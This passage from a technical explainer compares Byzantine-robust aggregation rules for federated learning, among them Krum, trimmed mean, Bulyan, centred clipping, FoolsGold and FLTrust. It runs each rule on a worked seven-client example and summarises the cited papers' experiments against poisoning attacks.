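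This protection fails if the server assumes too few attackers because, as Chen and colleagues point out, extreme values beyond the assumed number stay in the average. Suppose client 7 joins client 6 in sending −8 for the first coordinate. With f̂ = 2, the server drops both values, and the trimmed mean of that coordinate is 0.63. If the server uses f̂ = 1 instead, one −8 stays in the average and lowers it to −1.02.

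The median and the trimmed mean don't jump the way Multi-Krum does. When client 7 lowers its second coordinate from −0.4 to −0.96, neither changes, because the server was already dropping that value. More generally, when a value crosses the trimming line, it swaps places with another value that is equal to it at that moment, so the average changes smoothly. Rules that reject whole updates can respond abruptly to a tiny change, because crossing the line replaces one client's update with another's, which can have very different values.

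The drawback of working by coordinate is that the server can assemble an update unlike any the clients sent. No client sent (0.80, 0.00), which combines 0.80 from client 4 with a zero from client 1 or client 6. An ordinary average usually isn't any client's update either, but it always lies in the convex hull of the updates. With three or more coordinates, the coordinate-wise median may lie outside it. Suppose three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each coordinate has two zeros and a one, so the median is (0, 0, 0) and the model doesn't change. The mean is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which helps all three clients if each one's loss falls as its own coordinate rises and doesn't depend on the other two. Something similar could happen whenever clients' data mostly affect different parameters.

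In very small federations, the median and the trimmed mean are the same rule. With four clients and f̂ = 1, trimming leaves the middle two values, whose average is the usual definition of the median for an even number of values. Malkani checked this in 500 runs with four hospitals, and the two rules gave identical results every time.

The results for the example so far are:

| Rule | Output | Distance from honest mean |
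|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−0.50, 0.10) | 1.31 |
| Krum | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.30 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping five | (0.86, −0.04) | 0.27 |
| Median | (0.80, 0.00) | 0.22 |
| Trimmed mean | (0.73, 0.03) | 0.20 |

One invented round isn't enough to rank the rules. All four robust rules do much better than averaging, but they also lose most of client 5's contribution.

### Bulyan

Distance filters can miss a huge error in a single coordinate, and coordinate-wise rules can't detect that an update is strange as a whole. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, introduced Bulyan, which applies both kinds of filter in turn. As *FedGraM* (2025) describes it, the server:

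1. runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly, each time moving the chosen update from the received set to a selected set, until it has selected n − 2f̂ updates;
2. takes the median of the selected updates in each coordinate, and averages the n − 4f̂ values closest to that median.

Suppose there are eleven clients and f̂ = 2, so the server selects seven updates. Their values in one coordinate might be 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 50, the last from an attacker whose update otherwise looked normal enough to pass Krum. The median is 1.0, the three values closest to it are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the 50 has no effect. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this reduces the attacker's leeway to the order of 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates.

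Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 clients. With f̂ = 2 that is eleven, so it can't run on the seven-client example. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) uses slightly smaller counts, which make it easier to see where this minimum comes from. The server first selects n − 2f − 2 updates, then averages n − 4f − 2 values in each coordinate. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 updates to choose from, even in the last round of selection, so the server can't select more than n − 2f − 2. The second step discards 2f of the selected values in each coordinate, and at least one must remain, so n − 4f − 2 ≥ 1, which gives n ≥ 4f + 3.

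So Bulyan tolerates less than a quarter of the clients being Byzantine, compared with almost half for the trimmed mean. It also discards most of the values the server receives. In the example above, it uses only three of the eleven values in each coordinate. Bulyan needs seven clients to tolerate one attacker, so small federations can't use it. Malkani notes that the federations in FLamby, a benchmark of seven real medical datasets, have between two and six institutions each.

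### DnC

Later filters use evidence that distances and sorted coordinates can miss. DnC (divide and conquer), which Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr proposed in 2021, finds the main direction in which the updates vary. Colluding clients that push the same way create variation along one line, so a push too small to stand out in an update's total distance may still stand out along that line.

The server subtracts the mean from every update and finds the direction v along which the results are most spread out (the top singular vector). Client i's outlier score is then

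sᵢ = ((uᵢ − mean) · v)²,

its squared distance from the mean along that direction. The server discards the highest scores, usually some multiple of f̂ of them. Finding v for millions of parameters is expensive, so the server works with a random subset of coordinates. It repeats the process with fresh subsets and averages only the updates that pass every time.

The example has just two coordinates, so one pass will do. The mean of all seven updates is (−0.5, 0.1), and v points almost exactly along the first axis, towards client 6. The scores are:

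| Client | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier score | 2.25 | 1.96 | 2.56 | 1.69 | 0.50 | 56.26 | 0.99 |

If the server discards two updates, it removes those from clients 6 and 3. Client 6 has pulled the mean so far left that client 3, the honest client farthest to the right, looks like an outlier. Client 5 has the lowest score because its unusual coordinate is the second, which has almost no weight in v. The output is (0.68, 0.16), which is 0.13 from the honest mean and the best result so far.

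This outcome is luck, because DnC finds the direction of greatest variation, which with non-IID data may reflect a difference between honest clients. Without client 6 and with f̂ = 1, that direction would run towards client 5, and the server would discard client 5 and keep client 7.

### SignGuard

SignGuard, which Jian Xu and colleagues proposed in 2021, applies two tests to each update and keeps only those that pass both. In the first, the server rejects updates that are much longer or shorter than the median length. Client 6 fails this test because its update is 8.7 times the median length of 0.92.

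For the second screen, the server takes a random sample of coordinates and computes the share of each client's values that are positive, negative and zero. It groups clients with similar shares and trusts the largest group. Finally, it shortens any surviving update that is longer than the median length and averages all the survivors.

The signs can reveal a shift that is small in every coordinate. Suppose an honest update has a million coordinates, all around 0.01, and an attacker subtracts 0.02 from each. The resulting update has the same length as the honest one, so it passes a length check, but every sign has flipped. Real updates have mixed signs, so fewer would flip, but with so many coordinates even a modest change in the proportions of positive and negative signs is noticeable.

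Two coordinates are too few for sign counts to be useful, and client 7 has the same signs as honest client 3. Even with a million coordinates, the server would compare only the share of coordinates with each sign, so an attacker could change which coordinates are positive without changing how many are. The method also trusts the largest group, so an honest client whose data give it an unusual balance of signs has the same problem as under Krum.

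### FLDetector

The rules so far all compare clients with one another, whereas in FLDetector the server compares each client's updates with that client's earlier ones. This relies on an honest client's updates changing predictably as the model changes.

Khan and colleagues describe the procedure. Let θₜ be the model in round t. The server predicts client k's update as

predicted update = previous update + Ĥ(θₜ − θₜ₋₁),

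where Ĥ estimates how fast the updates change as the model moves. In calculus terms it approximates the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and the server estimates its effect from the last N rounds using a standard method called L-BFGS. The distance between the predicted and actual updates measures how suspicious the client is in that round. The server uses the scores from the last N rounds to cluster the clients, and treats the group with the higher average as malicious. It then stops training, removes those clients and starts again from the beginning. This is a harder boundary than Krum's, because a client on the wrong side loses its influence on the whole of training, not just on one round.

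The table of seven updates covers a single round, so FLDetector can't run on it. But a one-parameter case shows why it might treat client 5 better than the other rules do. Suppose a client's loss is ½h(w − a)², where a is the parameter value that suits its data best and h is the curvature. Its gradient is h(w − a), so if the model moves by 0.1, the gradient changes by 0.1h, whatever a is. A client whose best value is far from everyone else's is therefore as predictable as the rest. Unusual curvature would count against it, since the server uses the same Ĥ for every client.

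A consistent attacker benefits in the same way. If a Byzantine client computes an honest gradient and adds the same harmful vector to it every round, the previous update already contains that vector, so the prediction does too. The difference between predicted and actual updates is then no larger than for an honest client. SafeguardSGD would eventually catch this attacker, along with client 5. FLDetector is better suited to attackers whose poisoned updates change erratically from round to round, and it works only for clients that take part regularly enough to have a recent history.

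## Which updates does a soft boundary admit?

A soft boundary admits all of them, even client 6's, and the server only limits how far each one can move the average.

### Norm clipping

The simplest soft rule is norm clipping, also called norm bounding, in which the server shortens any update longer than a limit C before averaging:

clip(u) = u · min(1, C/‖u‖).

With C = 1, client 6's update shrinks from (−8, 0) to (−1, 0), and client 3's, which has length 1.10, shrinks slightly. The average is (0.49, 0.10), compared with (−0.50, 0.10) under plain averaging. It points within four degrees of the honest mean but is only 60 per cent as long, mainly because client 6's update still pulls the average backwards.

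Each attacker can now shift the average by at most C/n, which is 0.14 here. Even a small minority of attackers can still do harm if they collude, because their updates add up in full while honest updates partly cancel one another. Suppose 100 honest clients send updates of length 1 that are all at right angles to one another, which is roughly what happens in high dimensions when clients have little in common. Their sum has length √100 = 10. Ten attackers can cancel it completely by each sending an update of length 1 in the opposite direction, although they are only 9 per cent of the clients and the server clips none of their updates.

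The server can also fix the length of its own step. In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L0, L1)-Smoothness*, Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026) combine the updates with a robust rule, such as the geometric median, and then rescale the result to a set length. This keeps training stable on losses whose curvature rises with the gradient. The direction still depends entirely on the rule, so rescaling the plain average (−0.50, 0.10) would still move the model backwards.

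### Centred clipping

Norm clipping measures every update from zero. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, instead measure from a centre v and clip the differences:

new v = v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖).

Here xᵢ is client i's update and τ is the radius. Setting v = 0 gives norm clipping. By default, v is the previous round's aggregate and the server takes a single step, but it can repeat the step from the new v.

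Take the coordinate median (0.8, 0) as the centre and let τ = 0.5.

| Client | Distance from centre | Share kept | Difference after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, honest | 0.20 | 100% | (0.20, 0.00) |
| 2, honest | 0.22 | 100% | (0.10, 0.20) |
| 3, honest | 0.32 | 100% | (0.30, −0.10) |
| 4, honest | 0.10 | 100% | (0.00, 0.10) |
| 5, honest, unusual data | 1.08 | 46% | (−0.28, 0.42) |
| 6, Byzantine, crude | 8.80 | 6% | (−0.50, 0.00) |
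| 7, Byzantine, subtle | 0.50 | 100% | (−0.30, −0.40) |

The last column adds up to (−0.48, 0.22). A seventh of that is (−0.07, 0.03), so the new aggregate is (0.73, 0.03), which is 0.20 from the honest mean. (The trimmed mean gave almost the same answer, by coincidence.)

Clients 5, 6 and 7 now all contribute with the same magnitude, 0.5, in different directions. Client 5 loses more than half of its contribution, which is still better than losing all of it. Client 7 loses nothing because its update is exactly on the boundary.

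The output no longer jumps, though. Lowering client 7's second coordinate from −0.94 to −0.96 moved Multi-Krum's output by 0.37, but it moves the soft-boundary output by less than 0.001.

A single step also moves the result at most τ from the old centre, which slows recovery after a bad round. Suppose the previous aggregate was the poisoned average, (−0.50, 0.10). The server then clips all seven updates, because even the honest ones are more than 0.5 away, and one step reaches only (−0.18, 0.11). The model therefore moves in the wrong direction for another round. More steps would fix this but require more computation.

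### The geometric median

Because the geometric median minimises total distance, every client pulls on it with the same strength: moving towards an update reduces its distance at the same rate whether that update is near or far. No formula gives the answer directly, and the usual method, Weiszfeld's algorithm, finds it by repeated re-weighting:

1. Start from some point s.
2. Give each update the weight 1/‖xᵢ − s‖.
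3. Replace s with the weighted average, and repeat until s stops moving.

From (0.8, 0), the first step gives client 4 a weight of 10 and client 6 a weight of 0.11, and s moves to (0.81, 0.06). The second step reaches (0.81, 0.09). The limit is (0.80, 0.10), which is exactly client 4's update. The other six pulls largely cancel, leaving a net pull of 0.48, and it would take more than 1 to drag the median off client 4. (If s lands exactly on an update, step 2 divides by zero, so practical versions set a minimum distance.)

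This answer is 0.12 from the honest mean, closer than any previous rule's. But the geometric median has an error even without attackers. For the five honest clients alone, it is (0.88, 0.12), which is 0.13 from their mean, and its second coordinate is just over half of the mean's.

Karimireddy and colleagues showed that some robust aggregators can fail even without an attack. They trained on handwritten digits, making each digit half as common as the one before and computing each client's gradient from a single image. Gradients for the same digit resemble one another, so the middle of the batch lies among those for the most common digits. The geometric median, the coordinate median and Krum reached at most about 75 per cent accuracy, the combined share of the two most common digits. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this limit. One image per gradient is an extreme setting,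 and larger batches would reduce the differences between clients' gradients.

### Between the mean and the median

The mean minimises total squared distance instead of total distance. Zhao, Yu and Wan (2024), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, use a loss that combines the two. For an update at distance r, with threshold T, the loss is

r²/2 if r ≤ T, and T·r − T²/2 if r > T.

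Nearby updates therefore pull in proportion to their distance, as in an average, and distant ones all pull equally, with strength T, as in a geometric median. The server finds the minimum by running Weiszfeld's algorithm with weights min(1, T/r) instead of 1/r. A very large T makes every weight 1, which gives the mean, and a T close to zero makes the weights proportional to 1/r, which gives the geometric median.

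| Threshold T | Output for the seven updates | Distance from honest mean |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 (geometric median) | (0.80, 0.10) | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | (0.82, 0.08) | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | (0.71, 0.05) | 0.20 |
| 1 | (0.58, 0.11) | 0.24 |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.11) | 0.40 |
| above 7.5 (mean) | (−0.50, 0.10) | 1.31 |

A small T looks best in the table only because two of the seven clients are Byzantine. With the five honest clients alone, T = 1 gives exactly the honest mean, since none of them is more than 0.91 away from it.

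The Huber method uses the same weights as centred clipping and adds up the same clipped differences, but it divides the sum by the total weight, while centred clipping divides it by the number of clients. From (0.8, 0) with a radius of 0.5, the divisors are about 5.5 and 7 respectively, so centred clipping takes shorter steps towards the same point. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, prove that the two methods are equivalent in where repeated steps end up. A server that takes one step from last round's aggregate, as Karimireddy and colleagues recommend, stops short of that point.

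### Choosing the radius

Late in training, a fixed radius can be too large to stop even one attacker. Suppose every client except client 6 now sends a tenth of what it sent before, and the server still clips at C = 1. The honest mean is (0.08, 0.02), but client 6 can still send (−1, 0). The average is (−0.08, 0.01), so one attacker reverses the step again.

The right limit also differs between federations. To choose one for their experiments in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020) trained without attackers and measured the lengths of honest updates. The lengths were around 6 in a federation whose clients had similar data, and 1.5 to 2 in another whose clients' data differed more. A limit of 6 would let an attacker in the second federation send updates three or four times the usual length. A real server may never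 have an attack-free run in which to measure honest updates.

A radius can also be too small. In *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) clipped gradients to a maximum norm of C = 2 before applying a robust rule, with ten honest clients holding very different data and three attackers. This worked when the attackers reversed their gradients but failed completely when the attackers trained on wrong labels, probably because a client whose class the model no longer classifies correctly sends a large gradient to correct it, which the server then clips. Allouah and colleagues also prove that no fixed C preserves the guarantee of the robust rule applied after clipping.

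Their alternative, Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC), sets a new limit each round. The server sorts the n updates by length, computes k = 2(f̂/n)(n − f̂), rounded down, and shortens the k longest updates to the length of the next longest. With seven clients and f̂ = 2, k is 2, so the server shortens the updates of clients 6 and 3 to the length of client 1's, which is 1. If the honest updates shrank tenfold, so would the limit.

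Attackers can't raise this limit above the length of the longest honest update. Only two clients are Byzantine, so at least one of the three longest updates is honest, and the third longest can't be longer than that one. Attackers can lower the limit by sending short updates, but then the server clips only the two longest honest updates.

ARC runs before a robust rule and doesn't replace it. In the example it wouldn't alter the trimmed mean, because the server was already dropping the values that ARC changes. It made a large difference in a harder setting, where Allouah and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with one attacker among 17 clients and very uneven data. They also averaged every update with its nearest neighbours before applying each rule. With ARC, the worst accuracy across five attacks rose from 16 to 60 per cent for the geometric median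 and from 40.7 to 60.5 per cent for the trimmed mean, compared with 70 per cent for training without attackers.

ARC's benefit depends on where training starts. It limits the final step to the length of the longest honest gradient, which is useful only if honest gradients are reasonably short. In another experiment, on handwritten digits, Allouah and colleagues multiplied the model's initial parameters by up to five. At a factor of five, accuracy was around 10 per cent with or without ARC.

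Another adaptive method, ClippedClustering, comes from *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023). The server records the length of every update and clips at the median of all lengths so far. This needs no tuning, and a minority of attackers can't move the median far, but the median lags behind current lengths. If honest lengths fall steadily from 2 to 1 during training, the median at the end is about 1.5, so attackers can send updates 50 per cent longer than everyone else's without being clipped.

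Zhao, Yu and Wan instead derive the threshold T from sampling noise. If clients have similar data and m examples each, T should be proportional to √(d/m), up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of parameters. The server doesn't need to know how many clients are Byzantine. Clients with more data get a smaller threshold, because their gradients should be more accurate. In the experiments with unequal clients, T was 2/√mₖ for a client with mₖ examples. This also reduces how much influence a client gains by overstating the size of its dataset. The loss weights each client by mₖ, so its maximum influence is mₖ · 2/√mₖ = 2√mₖ, and claiming 100 times as much data increases that maximum by a factor of 10 instead of 100.

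For centred clipping, Karimireddy and colleagues say that the radius τ should follow the variance of the updates, and they rescale it when clients use momentum (a running average of their gradients). They also report that accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed between τ = 0.1, 10 and 1,000. But a radius of 1,000 probably clips nothing unless attackers send enormous updates, so the result may mean only that the attacks in the test did little harm to an ordinary average.

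### A soft rule that became a hard one

Wang and colleagues object that a soft rule always leaves obvious attackers some influence. Even if the server starts from the true honest mean, each distant attacker pulls the estimate away with strength τ. When the attackers all pull in the same direction, the error grows with their number and with the spread of the honest updates. Wang and colleagues instead use the truncated-quadratic loss. For an update at distance r from the estimate, this loss equals r²/2 up to the radius τ, like Huber's, and stays at τ²/2 beyond it. Because the loss is flat beyond the radius, updates there get zero weight. They describe this as clipping outliers, but only the loss is clipped, and the distant updates are discarded entirely.

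This is a hard boundary with a centre that moves. At each step the server adds up the differences for the updates within τ, ignores the rest, divides by n and moves the centre by the result. For the radius, Wang and colleagues derive

τ² = ((1 − δ)/δ) · (D² + V),

where δ is the Byzantine fraction, D is the distance from the current centre to the honest mean, and V is the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. The region is wider when there are fewer attackers or when honest clients differ more. The server knows neither D nor V, so it uses the coordinate median in place of the honest mean. For V, it takes the median absolute deviation in each coordinate (the median distance from the median), squares it, and adds up the squares.

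In the example, those deviations are 0.3 and 0.1, so the estimate of V is 0.10. With the coordinate median as the starting point, D is zero, and with δ = 2/7 the radius is √(2.5 × 0.10) = 0.5, the value in the clipping example above. The true V is 0.23, mostly from client 5. The median absolute deviation is largely insensitive to client 5, for the same reason that it is insensitive to client 6.

The server therefore drops clients 5 and 6 and keeps client 7, which is exactly on the boundary. The first step moves the centre to (0.84, −0.03), which puts client 7 at a distance of 0.505. Whether client 7 gets full weight or none now depends on a difference of 0.007 in τ. If the server keeps τ at 0.5, client 7 is excluded and the centre settles at (0.95, 0.05), the mean of clients 1 to 4. If the server recomputes τ from the new centre, τ grows to 0.507, client 7 stays, and the centre settles at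 (0.86, −0.04), the same result as Multi-Krum.

Truncation allows a larger radius than centred clipping against crude attackers. Any fixed radius between about 1.1 and 8 would exclude client 6 and keep everyone else, giving (0.75, 0.12), whereas centred clipping with a radius of 8 would leave client 6 with nearly all of its influence. However, a larger radius helps an attacker who can estimate it, because an update just inside the radius pulls with strength τ under either rule.

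Experiments by Wang and colleagues fit this picture. They trained on handwritten digits with 20 clients, five of them Byzantine. When the Byzantine clients sent the honest mean reversed and multiplied by nine, the truncated loss reached 96 per cent accuracy and the Huber loss 32 per cent. Against the A Little Is Enough attack, which hides a small shift within the normal spread of honest updates, the Huber loss did slightly better, with 95.9 per cent accuracy to the truncated loss's 95.0. With seven Byzantine clients, the gap widened to 94.3 against 91.5.

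Wang and colleagues chose the factor of nine so that the malicious updates would be outliers, and none of their six attacks is designed to place updates just inside the radius. One CIFAR-10 result also contradicts their explanation. Under the same kind of reversed-mean attack, accuracy with the Huber loss rose from 11 per cent with two attackers to 42 per cent with four, although the theory predicts a larger error with more attackers. Something else, perhaps the choice of threshold, must have contributed to the failure.

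### The robust learning rate

The robust learning rate (RLR) of Ozdayi and colleagues uses the signs of the client updates instead of a centre and radius. In each coordinate, the server counts each positive value as +1 and each negative value as −1, then adds them up. If the absolute value of the sum is at least a threshold θ, the server applies the average update in that coordinate. Otherwise it applies the average with its sign reversed.

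Ozdayi and colleagues designed RLR to defend against backdoors. They reason that attackers must push some parameters in a direction that most honest clients don't support, and that reversing those steps drives the model away from the backdoor. In a test on pictures of clothing, where clients had similar data, the backdoor succeeded every time against plain averaging, even when the server also clipped updates and added noise. With RLR it never succeeded, and overall accuracy fell only from 93.4 to 92.9 per cent. RLR slowed training, but they found that the server could switch it on near the end and still remove the backdoor.

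As a defence against untargeted attacks, RLR does badly on the seven updates. With θ = 3, six clients have a positive first coordinate and one has a negative one, so the signs sum to 5, which is above θ, and the server applies the average. Client 6 makes that average −0.5, so the model moves backwards although six of the seven updates point forwards. In the second coordinate the signs sum to 1, which is below θ, so the server turns the average of 0.1 into −0.1. The result, (−0.50, −0.10), is slightly worse than plain averaging. Clipping the updates to length 1 first gives (0.49, −0.10), which corrects only the first coordinate.

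The server would update the second coordinate in the wrong direction even without attackers. The five honest clients have three positive values, one negative and one zero, so their signs sum to 2 and the server would reverse their mean of 0.22, most of which comes from client 5. Reversal does little harm when honest clients disagree because of noise, since their mean is then close to zero, but when a few clients have rare data, it moves the model away from fitting that data.

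Zhao, Shi and colleagues class RLR as soft, presumably because it discards no clients. But it applies a sharp threshold to each coordinate rather than capping a client's influence or reducing it smoothly. Coordinates below the threshold get a weight of −1, which is harsher than the zero a hard boundary would assign. If a coordinate's total is exactly θ, a single client can also reverse the step there for everyone by changing its value from slightly positive to slightly negative.

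## Which updates does a semi-soft boundary admit?

How much of an update a semi-soft boundary admits depends mainly on what the server compares the client with to compute the score. FoolsGold compares each client with the other clients, while FLTrust compares it with an update that the server computes itself.

### FoolsGold

Krum selects updates that have close neighbours. An attacker who can register many fake clients, called sybils, can exploit this by having them send similar updates. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, instead treat close agreement as grounds for suspicion. They reason that honest clients send different updates because they hold different data, while sybils repeatedly send similar updates because they share a goal.

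"Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning" reports an experiment in which ten honest clients, each holding examples of a single digit, trained a digit classifier alongside sybils holding 1s labelled as 7s. With one sybil, the final model classified 36 per cent of 1s as 7s. With two, the figure rose to 96 per cent, because only one honest client had any 1s to counter them. FoolsGold was built for targeted attacks like this one.

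In each round, the server:

1. adds up all the updates each client has sent so far;
2. computes the cosine similarity between every pair of these totals, counting mainly the parameters that most affect the model's output;
3. notes each client's highest similarity to any other, vᵢ;
4. "pardons" clients that resemble a worse offender: if vⱼ is larger than vᵢ, it multiplies client i's similarity to client j by vᵢ/vⱼ;
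5. sets αᵢ to 1 minus client i's highest remaining similarity, then divides every α by the largest one, so that at least one client keeps full weight;
6. replaces each α with κ(ln(α/(1 − α)) + 0.5), cutting the result off at 0 and 1;
7. multiplies each update by its α and adds the results to the model.

Pardoning protects an honest client whose updates happen to resemble a sybil's. If the client's highest similarity is 0.5, and it is to a sybil whose own highest similarity is 1, the server halves the client's score to 0.25.

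Step 6 deals with large numbers of sybils. If 990 sybils each kept a weight of 0.01, together they would have about as much influence as ten honest clients. With κ = 1, the value Fung and colleagues used, step 6 turns any α below about 0.38 into 0 and any above about 0.62 into 1. So FoolsGold is close to a hard rule, with partial weights only in the narrow band between those values. In a test with 990 sybils and ten honest clients, FoolsGold prevented the attack, but the attack succeeded when step 6 was removed.

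On the seven updates, counting both coordinates equally, FoolsGold does very badly.

| Client | Most similar client | Similarity | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, honest | 3 | 0.996 | 0 |
| 2, honest | 4 | 0.996 | 0 |
| 3, honest | 1 | 0.996 | 0 |
| 4, honest | 2 | 0.996 | 0 |
| 5, honest, unusual data | 2 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 6, Byzantine, crude | 5 | −0.22 | 1 |
| 7, Byzantine, subtle | 3 | 0.83 | 0 |

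Client 5 now gets full weight, and client 7 gets none. But clients 1 to 4 look like sybils, and client 6 looks independent because no other client's update points backwards. The weighted sum is (−7.8, 0.9), while the unweighted sum of all seven updates is (−3.5, 0.7).

This is partly unfair to FoolsGold. Fung and colleagues leave oversized updates to other filters, although shortening client 6's update to length 1 would still give (−0.8, 0.9). Two coordinates also leave honest clients little room to differ, whereas in a real model the random choice of training examples helps to separate them. When Fung and colleagues varied the honest clients' data from one class each to identical mixtures, five sybils never succeeded more than 1 per cent of the time. That success rate doesn't measure how much weight the honest clients kept, however, and in a separate test on network-intrusion data, FoolsGold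 penalised an honest client as if it were colluding with the attacker.

Fung and colleagues acknowledge that FoolsGold fails against a lone attacker. They suggest running Multi-Krum with f̂ = 1 alongside it, and in their test the combination stopped a single attacker and five sybils at the same time.

Sybils can also disguise their agreement. Two of them can add a random vector to one update and subtract it from the other, so the updates look different but their sum is unchanged. This attack worked on handwritten digits when the server compared all the parameters, many of which correspond to pixels that are always black. It failed when the server compared only the most influential 10 per cent or fewer, but at 1 per cent, honest clients began to look like colluders too. In a second attack, sybils track their own similarity and send poisoned updates only when it is low. To stay below a similarity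 of 0.01, an attacker would need at least ten sybils for every honest client opposing them, which is difficult but possible for someone who can create accounts freely.

FoolsGold needs access to individual updates, so it can't run with secure aggregation, which hides them from the server. Its full version also needs a history for every client, and *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients. Fung and colleagues turned off the history in most of their experiments, so those results mainly show how well similarity within a single round works.

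### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, blame the failures of earlier defences on the lack of any client the server can be sure of. Their server therefore collects a small clean dataset of its own, the root dataset, usually of 100 examples. In each round it trains on these data just as a client would, which gives a server update g₀. It then:

1. scores each client by the cosine similarity cᵢ between its update uᵢ and g₀, replacing negative scores with zero;
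2. rescales every update to the length of g₀;
3. averages the rescaled updates, weighted by the scores.

As a formula, the new aggregate is

Σ max(cᵢ, 0) · (‖g₀‖/‖uᵢ‖) · uᵢ, divided by Σ max(cᵢ, 0).

The server update sets the direction and the length but isn't part of the average. In the example, g₀ is (1, 0).

| Client | Score | Rescaled update | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, honest | 1.00 | (1.00, 0.00) | 20% |
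| 2, honest | 0.98 | (0.98, 0.22) | 20% |
| 3, honest | 1.00 | (1.00, −0.09) | 20% |
| 4, honest | 0.99 | (0.99, 0.12) | 20% |
| 5, honest, unusual data | 0.22 | (0.22, 0.98) | 4% |
| 6, Byzantine, crude | 0 | (−1.00, 0.00) | 0% |
| 7, Byzantine, subtle | 0.78 | (0.78, −0.62) | 16% |

The output is (0.92, −0.01), which is 0.26 from the honest mean. Client 6 has no influence, but client 7 has more than three times as much as client 5. Rescaling also helps client 7, because its update was shorter than the server's and the server lengthens it by more than half. Cao and colleagues lengthen short updates on purpose, because they expect them to be more likely to be honest. If the server only shortened long updates, the output would be (0.83, 0.02), slightly closer to the honest mean. Cao and colleagues also tested this variant, and on handwritten digits it did almost as well as the full method.

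A better root dataset wouldn't put the two clients in the right order. Even if g₀ were exactly the honest mean, client 5 would score 0.47 and client 7 would score 0.59.

### What the clean dataset buys

Attackers can't improve their scores by outnumbering everyone else. Every update with a positive score also points at least partly in the server's direction, so the average can never point directly against it. Suppose three more attackers join the example and copy client 7, so that half of the ten clients are Byzantine. The output becomes (0.88, −0.20), which is on the wrong side but still points partly in the server's direction.

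More attackers could turn the output further. Because the server divides by the total score, a federation of only attackers could turn it almost 90 degrees by sending updates nearly perpendicular to g₀. When honest clients are present, such updates get very little weight. Before the division, a client at angle θ to g₀ contributes cos θ · sin θ perpendicular to g₀, which is largest at 45 degrees. Client 7, at 39 degrees, is already close to the most harmful angle.

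Cao and colleagues prove that the final model stays within a bounded distance of the best one however many clients are malicious. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, that clients take one local step per round, and that every client's data and the root data come from the same distribution. The bound doesn't depend on the number of honest clients, but it grows roughly with √(2d·log 6/m₀), where d is the number of parameters and m₀ the number of root examples. For a million parameters and 100 examples, that factor is about 190, so the theorem guarantees little for a neural network.

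The experiments are more encouraging. Most used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. On CIFAR-10 without an attack, the error rate was 16 per cent for plain averaging and 18 per cent for FLTrust. FLTrust's error rate stayed at or below 20 per cent under every attack tested, including one designed against it by an attacker who knew every client's update. The trimmed mean's error rate reached 72 per cent under an attack designed against it.

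Client updates still improve the model. On handwritten digits, FLTrust had an error rate of 5 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for a server that trained only on its own 100 examples. Setting negative scores to zero was essential. Without that step, the error rate was 28 per cent with no attack and about 90 per cent under attack.

It is less clear how large a malicious majority FLTrust can withstand. For the adaptive attack on unevenly distributed digit data, Cao and colleagues give a limit of 90 per cent in one passage and "over 40%" in another. On CIFAR-10, they report up to 60 per cent.

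### When the root data are unrepresentative

If the server's data are unusual, the server gives more weight to clients whose updates are unusual in the same way. Suppose g₀ were client 5's update, (0.2, 0.9). Client 5 would then get 48 per cent of the total weight and client 1 about 10 per cent. The output would be (0.57, 0.48), which is 0.35 from the honest mean. That is farther than with g₀ = (1, 0), even though both attackers would get no weight.

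Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing an increasing share of the root dataset from a single class. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10, where a balanced dataset would have 10 per cent in each class.

| Share of root data from one class | No attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |

With ten classes, guessing would give a 90 per cent error rate. At 60 per cent bias, the model looks almost normal until someone attacks it, so an operator who checked only its ordinary accuracy could miss the problem.

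A server can't easily check whether its root data resembles the clients' data, which it isn't allowed to see. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google, which asked employees to type on Gboard to create a root dataset. Even if the employees are honest, their typing probably isn't representative of all Gboard users.

### One root dataset per group

*FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) proposes dividing the clients into groups with similar data. Each group reports to an intermediate server, called a fog node, which has its own root dataset and runs FLTrust on that group. A central server then combines the nodes' results, by plain averaging in the simplest version. An honest client whose data is unusual for the whole federation might be ordinary within its group.

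The test used 100 clients, 20 per cent of them malicious, divided into ten groups by the class that dominated each client's data. The figures are accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust, averaging the nodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 54.0% |
| Wrong labels | 52.8% | 50.0% |
| Designed for Krum | 32.1% | 48.4% |
| Designed for the trimmed mean | 32.6% | 51.7% |

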